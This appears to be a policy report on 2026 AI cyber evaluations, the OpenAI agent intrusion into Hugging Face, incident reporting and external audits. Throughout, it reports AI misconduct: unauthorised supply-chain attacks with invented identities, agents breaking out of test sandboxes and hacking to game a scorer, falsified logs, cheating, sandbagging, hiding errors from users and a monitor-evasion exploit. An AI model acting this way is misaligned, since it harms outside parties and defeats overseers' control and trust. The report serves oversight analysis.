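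In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer version finished 6 of 10 runs. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 runs, which the earlier version had never done. A government that has tested one version of a model may therefore overestimate how much it knows about the next, even when both have the same name.

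The Last Ones was an easy target because it had no security staff or defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that the test could not show whether it could beat good defences.

The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a research company with separate networks for office work, administration and research. AISI planted no route through it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model starts without login details and has to obtain the credentials of the research network's main administrator. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reported that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. In the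 results published on 1 December, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

The Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. But a mistake in the range's router let them appear to connect from inside the network, so they skipped part of the intended break-in. No security team was watching, some Windows protections were off, and the software lacked recent patches. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably breach any well-defended organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). He added that many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

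### The uncertainty in ten runs

A model that finishes 3 of 10 runs may have a true success rate above or below 30 percent, because the result depends partly on chance. A 95 percent interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For 3 of 10, the range is about 7 to 65 percent. At any lower rate, the model would have less than a 2.5 percent chance of finishing three or more runs, and at any higher rate, it would have less than a 2.5 percent chance of finishing three or fewer.

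| Model and range | Runs finished | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones, first report | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, The Last Ones, May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The two Mythos intervals overlap for most of their length. If both versions had the same true success rate, ten runs of each would differ by three or more successes roughly a quarter of the time. The increase from three to six is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself, though AISI had other evidence, including the Cooling Tower result. The first GPT-5.5 figure comes from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The figure had changed to 3 of 10 by AISI's May post, a difference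 that could change a ranking but has almost no statistical significance.

This matters if a government wants to base a restriction on a score. Suppose it decides to restrict any model that can finish the range more than half the time, and gives each model ten runs. A model with a true success rate of 60 percent would succeed in five or fewer of those runs, and so would not be restricted, in about 37 percent of tests. With 100 runs, it would miss the threshold in about 3 percent of tests.

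Testers could afford more runs. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, so 100 runs would cost around $17,000, and testers can run many at once. Checking what the model did in each run is probably the larger burden. According to its list of publications, AISI has released open-source tools for both problems. One helps people review long records of an agent's work, and another concentrates runs where the results are still uncertain.

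Ten runs are enough for some decisions, though. Three successes in ten clearly show that a model can take over an undefended network. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, and a model with a 30 percent chance per attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts about 83 percent of the time. Extra runs would not have corrected Zero Energy's router, because all the runs used the same faulty network. Only testing on another range, or having another team check this one, can catch that kind of error.

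### Testing with the safeguards off

AISI switches off a model's cyber classifiers for these tests because otherwise it couldn't tell whether a model failed for lack of skill or because a classifier blocked it. Officials care about the underlying skill because someone who stole the model could run it without the classifiers, a jailbreak might get past them, and vetted users often work with fewer of them. But the tests don't measure what an ordinary customer could do. After the Zero Energy result, OpenAI said that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

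Safeguards need to be tested separately from capabilities, and assessing overall risk requires both kinds of test. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's specialists took to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. The specialists still found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested.

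In September, AISI published a test of whether a model would attack targets it had no permission to attack. It tested GPT-6 Astra before release, with the classifiers off. Astra had to complete a security exercise in a simulation that also contained imitation internet services outside the exercise's scope. In 29.2 percent of runs, it completed a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people will install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes how Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

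Those percentages would fit 14 successes for Astra and 3 for Sol, in 48 runs each. If that was the sample, the intervals are about 17 to 44 percent for Astra and 1 to 17 percent for Sol, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. It is less clear what the gap means, because a completed attack requires both the willingness to overstep and the skill to succeed. A more capable model could score higher without being more willing.

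The instructions also left some room for misunderstanding. Astra often asked for permission, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, in some cases after noting that it was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked the others.

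By contrast, OpenAI reported in the model's system card that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Both findings can be correct, because Astra may behave better in ordinary office programming and worse in a hacking exercise where an attack is the quickest way to finish. The 29.2 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often Astra would attack someone in normal use, but it is good evidence that the classifiers and other outer controls are needed.

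Such testing can cause harm. In late July, AISI ran 122 attempts at two cyber challenges with internet access and some safety filters off. In 19 cases, agents took unauthorised action online, some of it against real people and organisations, according to the technical paper that Willison quoted. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. AISI published an account of the episode in its *Incident Report*. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

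### Models that recognise a test

AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its supply-chain result. A model that notices it is in a simulation may behave better than it would elsewhere, or take more risks because it concludes that nobody can be hurt. Testers can't correct the score without knowing which effect occurred. OpenAI's system card lists the same limitation for its tests of Astra.

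Models can also cheat, and in July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the answer in a way the testers didn't intend is credited with a skill it may not have. The opposite problem is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly. AISI has tried ten methods of detecting it. High scores are usually easier to interpret than low ones, because testers can check the record of a successful attack to confirm that the model carried it out, while a failure has many possible causes.

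One of those causes is the token budget. AISI found that models kept improving up to the 100-million-token limit on its ranges, and it expected further gains with a higher limit. A test result is therefore closer to a minimum estimate of what a model can do than a maximum.

Tests also can't show which leading model is more dangerous once all of them pass. AISI keeps a set of shorter tasks and compares the models' success with the time that human experts need. Only six of these tasks take a person eight hours or more, and by May, Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a small token budget. The 30 days of government access under the US executive order are enough to run an existing range several times, but not to build a new one like Zero Energy, which took five months.

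### Reliance on developers' goodwill

A developer that dislikes an institute's findings can withhold its next model, which gives the institute a reason to soften its criticism. Britain's AISI published an unflattering report on GPT-6 Astra in September, and OpenAI still let it test GPT-6.2 Astra before release, which is somewhat reassuring. One case can't show how a company would behave if a report threatened a major launch. OpenAI had already released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before the Zero Energy results came out, so publishing them didn't delay a sale.

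The British institute also needs the American government's tolerance, because most leading developers are American. The American government asked them not to share unreleased models with AISI, but later dropped the request. Had they complied, AISI could have lost much of its access even if the companies were still willing to provide it.

### Joint tests between countries

The British and American institutes agreed to work together in April 2024. That November and December they published the results of joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The Kimi K3 report shows a practical benefit of this cooperation. AISI and CAISI used The Last Ones with the same token limit as before, so they could compare the Chinese model directly with American ones within a week of its release, but they could not run their full set of tests because of the way the model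 was hosted.

A wider group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, works mainly on evaluation methods. AISI described a joint exercise in July 2025 that tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The network published points of agreement and open questions about how to run evaluations in February 2026, and again after a meeting in Seoul that July. AISI's testing software, Inspect, has been free for anyone to use since 2024.

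Shared methods let a smaller country repeat a test without designing its own, and let two governments that disagree about a model use the same measurement. They don't give anyone access to a model that its developer won't provide. They can also spread mistakes, since every institute that copied a cyber range with a faulty router would get the same misleading result, so some independent duplication is worth funding.

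### Publication and public trust

ABC News contrasted AI testing with car safety, where a US agency crashes vehicles into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. AISI tests AI systems and shares the data with the public, but it doesn't set national standards. Because of AISI's Zero Energy result, the NCSC told British organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, to fix flaws within hours and to take offline any old systems they can't monitor. Haigh said none of the advice was new, but a company's security chief can now show the board a specific result when asking for money.

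The success rates, costs and known faults that AISI published would give an attacker little help. This weakens the security argument for CAISI's silence, at least for similar summaries. The case for secrecy is stronger for the working attacks themselves and for the National Security Agency's classified benchmark.

It is harder to establish whether publication makes people trust the testers. DSIT expects AISI's regular *Frontier AI Trends Report* to improve public understanding, which seems likely for those who read it. But someone can understand a result and trust the government less because of it, for example after learning that a model beat the government's hardest test on the first attempt. An experiment could separate the two effects by randomly giving people either a full test report or only an official assurance, then asking whom they would trust to test the next model.

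## The July 2026 agent intrusions and the reporting of incidents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry. The attack lasted three days, and nobody had told the agents to carry it out. Hugging Face announced it before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. In late July, AISI's test agents also tried to attack real targets online, but failed.

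### Who knew what, and when

An agent is a model that can use software tools and work through a long task with little supervision. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, and had lowered their safeguards to measure their full capabilities. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release carried out most of the activity.

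| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents | OpenAI mentions nobody who noticed |
| Late May | Agents exchange messages and reach the internet against the rules | One internal team |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after heavy agent activity causes an outage | The response leaders, who were unaware of the message board |
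| 11 to 13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Not OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| 19 July | An OpenAI alert flags unusual activity on its own network | OpenAI's security team |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face | The two companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs | The public |

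Someone at OpenAI had therefore seen the important signs about eight weeks before the company understood them. The leaders who handled the outage fixed the weaknesses they knew about and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

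OpenAI learned of its role almost by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) bases this account on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

OpenAI claims in its technical report that the guardrails it uses for released products, which it had deliberately left off, would have detected the attack. AISI also switches off blocking classifiers when it tests capabilities, but a monitor that only alerts a person hardly affects the score, so capability testing was a poor reason to go without one. OpenAI has since promised much more computing power for monitoring its agents' written reasoning.

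OpenAI updated its public account as it learned more. In its first post, it said the agents had been after the test's answers. A week later, it added that they had also got into four accounts on four other services, and that it had so far found nothing else as severe. OpenAI put these dated updates at the top of the original post, so readers can see what it said at each stage. This is a sensible way to publish early, because a first report on an incident this complicated will probably contain errors.

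### What the outside investigators could see

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

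They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. They also corrected the first account of the motive, finding that many agents had impossible tasks and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI reported the same motive in August, and added that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that no model had ever solved. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's post-mortem, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Better protection for the answers would have left the motive in place, but removing broken tasks, or giving agents an acceptable way to give up, might have weakened it.

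Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had deliberately created false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts. These were small tests and easy to spot, but an investigator still can't rely on an agent's record of its own actions without checking it against something the agent could not alter.

OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs as outside the investigation's scope. The investigation also excluded the earlier incidents in training. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI to answer the most important question for oversight, which is who inside the company knew about the warning signs.

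OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say the text discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit they worried that the report might make developers less willing to invite outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the investigation's terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and wanted a law to require this if companies refused. METR itself has called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether planned repairs would work. It acknowledges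 that these could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### The Medicare portal and other delays

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent gained access to the Medicare portal of Services Australia, a government agency. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened and 10 to 40 days after the discovery.

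Hugging Face detected its intruder and could begin repairs at once, but the Australian government had to wait for OpenAI. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, notes that organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days. On that schedule, Australian investigators would have had six days left to save the evidence.

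The same piece counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. In about half, the agent's actions reached an outside party. In Anthropic's tests, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left machines connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed three such breaches on 30 July, from tests going back to April.

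| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's own notice |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | August | To the government on 10 September |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | No date given | 30 July |
| Anthropic, false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | About 28 September | By October |
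| Google, three companies | May | No date given | Google confirmed it after about four months |
| Meta | No date given | No date given | Between July and October |

Quick reporting depends on good monitoring, so a deadline alone has limited effect. In the case of the false tip, a rule that gave Anthropic three days to report would have made no difference for the first 72 days, because the company did not know what its model had done.

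### The ten practices of October 2026

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test highly capable agents. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the practices as the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing the environments where AI models are tested.

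NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as an event in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator set. The limits can be explicit or implied, and the event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near-miss is an event that stops short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

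Under these definitions, OpenAI arguably had a control incident in late May, when its agents reached the internet against the rules. The first message on 12 May looks more like a near-miss. Developers still have to decide for themselves which actions are "significant". A control incident doesn't have to involve hacking. Anthropic's false police tip would probably qualify, because the agencies' definition includes unauthorised communication with outsiders.

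If an attacker hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, the agencies treat its actions as instructed, so they don't count the event as a control incident. The TechRadar piece calls this a blind spot. The distinction helps engineers, because a hijacked agent needs a different fix from one that acted on nobody's instructions. But the owner of the damaged system has the same problem either way, so a duty to warn victims should cover both.

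The practices fall into five stages, which the National Law Review summarises in detail:

| Stage | What the developer should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls and train staff to respond | Limit communication between agents to the intended channels |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity and test the monitors | Keep agents away from the monitoring logs |
| Respond | Preserve evidence and shut the activity down | Pause similar agents as well |
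| Recover | Verify containment before restarting | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls catch it |
| Report | Tell affected parties, the government and the public | Share timelines and transcripts with the victim's responders |

The recovery stage might have helped most in July. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system without knowing about the message board. Replaying the earlier activity could have revealed that agents were still able to communicate.

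A developer reporting an incident should first notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised, including those used only to reach another target. It should then meet any legal duty to report to CISA or the police. After that, the agencies invite it to give CAISSI and the NSA more detail about control incidents and near-misses, especially what the agents did without permission and why. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the public should get details where appropriate and "as early as feasible", a phrase a developer could use to defend almost any delay.

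The practices are voluntary, but the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, which would give them some force in lawsuits and contracts. NIST also plans to revise its general guidance on incident response and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

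### Triggers and deadlines for a reporting duty

*Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) argues for tying reporting requirements to public policy purposes. This helps with AI incidents because different purposes need different reports. A victim needs a warning within hours, even if the developer doesn't yet know the cause. Other developers need an explanation they can use to check their own systems, which takes longer. Slides from NIST's May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), similarly distinguish the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from a formal notice to a government body.

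Lawmakers first have to decide which incidents trigger the duty to report. If the law covers only proven harm, a developer can stay silent about agents that escaped and did nothing serious, even though the next escape may be worse. If it covers every near-miss, officials may receive more reports than they can review, because agents in training often probe their limits. A reasonable compromise would require an individual report whenever an agent reaches an outside system without permission or defeats a major control. Developers could report lesser events in periodic summaries.

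The reporting deadline should probably start when the developer has good reason to suspect an incident. A Senate bill would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours, The Vanguard USA reported, and some state and EU laws already set deadlines. In September, general US rules for reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure were expected soon, but Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, found that key details were still uncertain.

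Under a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face would have been on time if the period began on 19 July. Its notice to Australia would have been at least a week late. The first notice could be short, covering the affected system, the dates and whether the activity had stopped. A fuller report could follow after a month or two. The law would also have to require basic monitoring and the preservation of logs, so that companies couldn't avoid the deadline by not looking for incidents.

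### What aviation has tested

American aviation has about fifty years of experience with the remaining choices: who receives a report, who can read it and how the law protects the person who sends it. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew.

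The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began receiving the reports. NASA removes identifying details, publishes a searchable database and warns about hazards.

The FAA can't use these reports to punish the pilots who send them. If it learns of a violation some other way, it waives the penalty when the violation was unintentional, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA has found no violation by that pilot in the previous five years. Neither protection applies to accidents or crimes.

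NASA has received more than two million reports, which is strong evidence that people will report mistakes if the law protects them. The reports' contribution to safety is harder to measure, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. The reports also can't show how common a problem is, since pilots choose whether to send them.

Like NASA, CAISSI has no power to punish anyone, so it is a better recipient of near-miss reports than a regulator. But the whole industry would benefit only if CAISSI circulated the lessons from those reports, and it has published few assessments since June. The NSA is a less natural choice because it also spies on foreign networks.

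Confidentiality would also be harder to maintain. Thousands of pilots might have made a particular mistake, but only a handful of companies run tests like OpenAI's, so removing a company's name may not disguise it. CAISSI could combine several companies' reports before publishing. The aviation model works better for individual engineers. Someone on the OpenAI team that saw the signs in May could have sent a protected report without waiting for senior leaders to recognise the problem. A law would need to protect that person from dismissal as well as from government penalties.

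Aviation relies much less on confidentiality for accidents. Airlines must notify the NTSB immediately, and the board investigates and publishes its findings. Federal law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, but victims can still use the underlying facts. AI incident reporting could follow the same division, with confidential reports of near-misses and published investigations of serious intrusions.

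### Attackers, rivals and the fear of penalties

A developer has good reason to withhold a working method of attack until the software's maker has repaired the flaw it uses. In its first post, OpenAI did not name the product its agents had exploited, but said it was helping the maker fix the flaw. It named the product a week later. Disclosing the dates, the number of agents involved and how long it took anyone to notice would do little to help an attacker.

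Competitors might learn more, because an explanation of why an agent misbehaved can reveal how its developer trained it. For this reason, OpenAI limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty and withheld some figures. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the investigators paraphrased other passages and still published a 91-page analysis. Companies can therefore protect much of their commercial information without keeping an incident secret. Damage to a company's reputation is harder to avoid, but requiring every developer to report incidents would at least mean that honest companies weren't the only ones to suffer it.

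Penalties can discourage reporting, as the FAA's first year showed. A developer that expects a fine for every control incident has reason to call an incident a near-miss, or to avoid investigating closely enough to tell the difference. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by reserving the heaviest fines for developers that conceal incidents, report them late or destroy logs. A prompt and complete report would then protect the developer from government penalties for an unintentional first failure, but not from claims by people its agents harmed.

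This protection needs a limit, or a company could report the same failure every few months and change nothing. The limit could be modeled on the FAA's five-year condition, so that a developer that reported an escape and then restarted its agents without fixing the cause would lose the protection the next time.

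## The White House Accord and outside auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to control their most capable models and to let outsiders check whether the controls work. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

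### Four layers of control

The text of the Accord fits on one page, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promises to do four things:

1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as the developer intends) during training and use, and ensure that they don't hack into systems.
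2. Give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same controls.
4. Designate an independent committee of its board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and see that the company acts on them.

Illinois requires audits by law, but the Accord has no legal force. It sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might later "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

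Banks and listed companies already use much the same structure. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* argues that a general duty to have working controls may outlast detailed technical rules, which could soon be obsolete. The article also points out that the Accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what methods auditors should use, what they should report or whether anyone must publish the results. The Accord also doesn't say what the board committee must do about a serious finding, or guarantee the auditor access to any particular records or staff.

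A company could therefore hire a consultancy for a week, show it one monitoring tool, give the report to two directors and plausibly claim to have kept its promise. The public could not compare that audit with a thorough one.

### The December milestones

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and agreed on some dates. CNA (2026), carrying a Reuters report, and Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) give the details from the White House statement.

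| Deadline | What the companies agreed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | Its size and authority |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and what the auditor may see |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | When the controls must be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | Who decides whether the standards are high enough |
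| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Whether anyone outside the company learns its conclusions |

The companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to apply. If an auditor starts on 31 December and the committee meets on 31 January, the directors will probably be reviewing plans, because the auditor will have had little time to test anything.

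The companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls. The industry may therefore end up writing the standards for its own audits. Starting with the industry is reasonable because its engineers know the systems best, but the Forum could at least publish a draft for comment, as it did with its severity scale for jailbreaks.

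On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is supposed to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026). The report is therefore due around 1 February, just after the second set of deadlines, which will give the administration a chance to check on progress.

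### What an audit would examine

A capability test measures what a model can do. OpenAI arranged for outside teams to run many such tests on GPT-5, examining its skill at hacking, planning laboratory work and deceiving its overseers. An audit checks whether the company's claims about its safeguards are true and whether its staff follow its rules, and most of the evidence for this comes from records and interviews.

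A capability test before the July intrusion could have shown that OpenAI's agents were able to break into servers. An auditor would have asked why no monitor was watching them, who had seen their message board in May, and whether anyone had tested the repairs before restarting the agents. Acting on the answers could have prevented the attack, even without new information about the model's skills.

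Brundage (2026) addresses the problem that outsiders can't reliably judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. He and his co-authors propose four levels of assurance, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The lowest is a time-limited audit, and the highest is continuous checking that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. A common scale would let readers tell a brief review from a deep one when two companies both say they "passed an audit".

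A pilot review at OpenAI has already shown what outside researchers can find with inside access. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring agents. They found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security limits and act with all of their users' permissions. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs, as they would in a full audit.

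Auditors also need to see training, because it can produce behaviour that a test shortly before release might miss. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised future versions of itself to hide errors from users.

Six companies promised to hire auditors by the end of the year, but they may have difficulty finding enough qualified ones. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) pointed out in June that there were not yet agreed evaluation methods or a supply of certified assessors.

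### What makes an auditor independent

The usual worry about outside auditors is that they depend on their clients for money. Before Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about as much from advising the company as from auditing it, so it had good reason not to upset its client. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company and take no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Free services complicate this rule. For example, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack took no payment from OpenAI but used its models for free.

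Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. American banks and nuclear plants pay fees that fund their regulators, but they can't choose their examiners or replace a strict one. After Enron, Congress made independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for appointing a listed company's auditor. The Accord's board committee receives the auditor's reports, but the text doesn't give it the power to appoint or dismiss the auditor. Adding that power would be an easy improvement.

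An auditor also has to be free to choose what to look at. Suppose a monitor fails to record 1 percent of agents' sessions. An auditor who picks 300 sessions at random has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one unrecorded session. If the company picks the 300, the sample may contain none, so a clean result would be weak evidence about the rest.

An auditor's report can go to managers, directors, a government agency or the public. Managers can fix a flaw but can also shelve an embarrassing finding. Directors can overrule managers, though they share the company's interest in a quick launch. A government agency could compare several companies. The public needs to know what the auditor examined, what it concluded and what it was not allowed to see, but doesn't need instructions for evading a monitor. In the summer pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad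 summary. This division is sensible in principle, but METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers could not judge how much was missing.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with much the same access as employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

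Anthropic has started its programme, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, UA.News reported in *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will be able to publish without approval but will see less than METR does.

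OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) for misbehaviour that the company's own tests missed. Transluce will check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than an auditor.

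| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six | Two | Six |
| Period | Under way by 15 October | 21 July to 11 August | Four months, with no start date announced |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort | Agreed models, periods and questions, and staff OpenAI selects |
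| What the company can withhold | Customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | Not published in detail | Material that raises security, intellectual property or technical problems |
| Publication | No veto, and METR can publicly dispute redactions | A broad summary | Two reports, though OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |

Apollo's agreement has some useful protections. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reported that OpenAI can't withhold data simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But it can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

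In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz considers the four organisations credible and welcomes the work, but says it falls well short of Altman's pledge. For example, the evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal chat, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also consider the agreements a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he had asked colleagues why they were negotiating over access that Altman had already promised.

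Mowshowitz's most serious objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI presenting the assessments as support for its commitments under the Accord. The assessment that most closely matches the Accord's third layer is a second METR assessment, which would test OpenAI's monitors. In November, OpenAI and METR had still not agreed on its scope.

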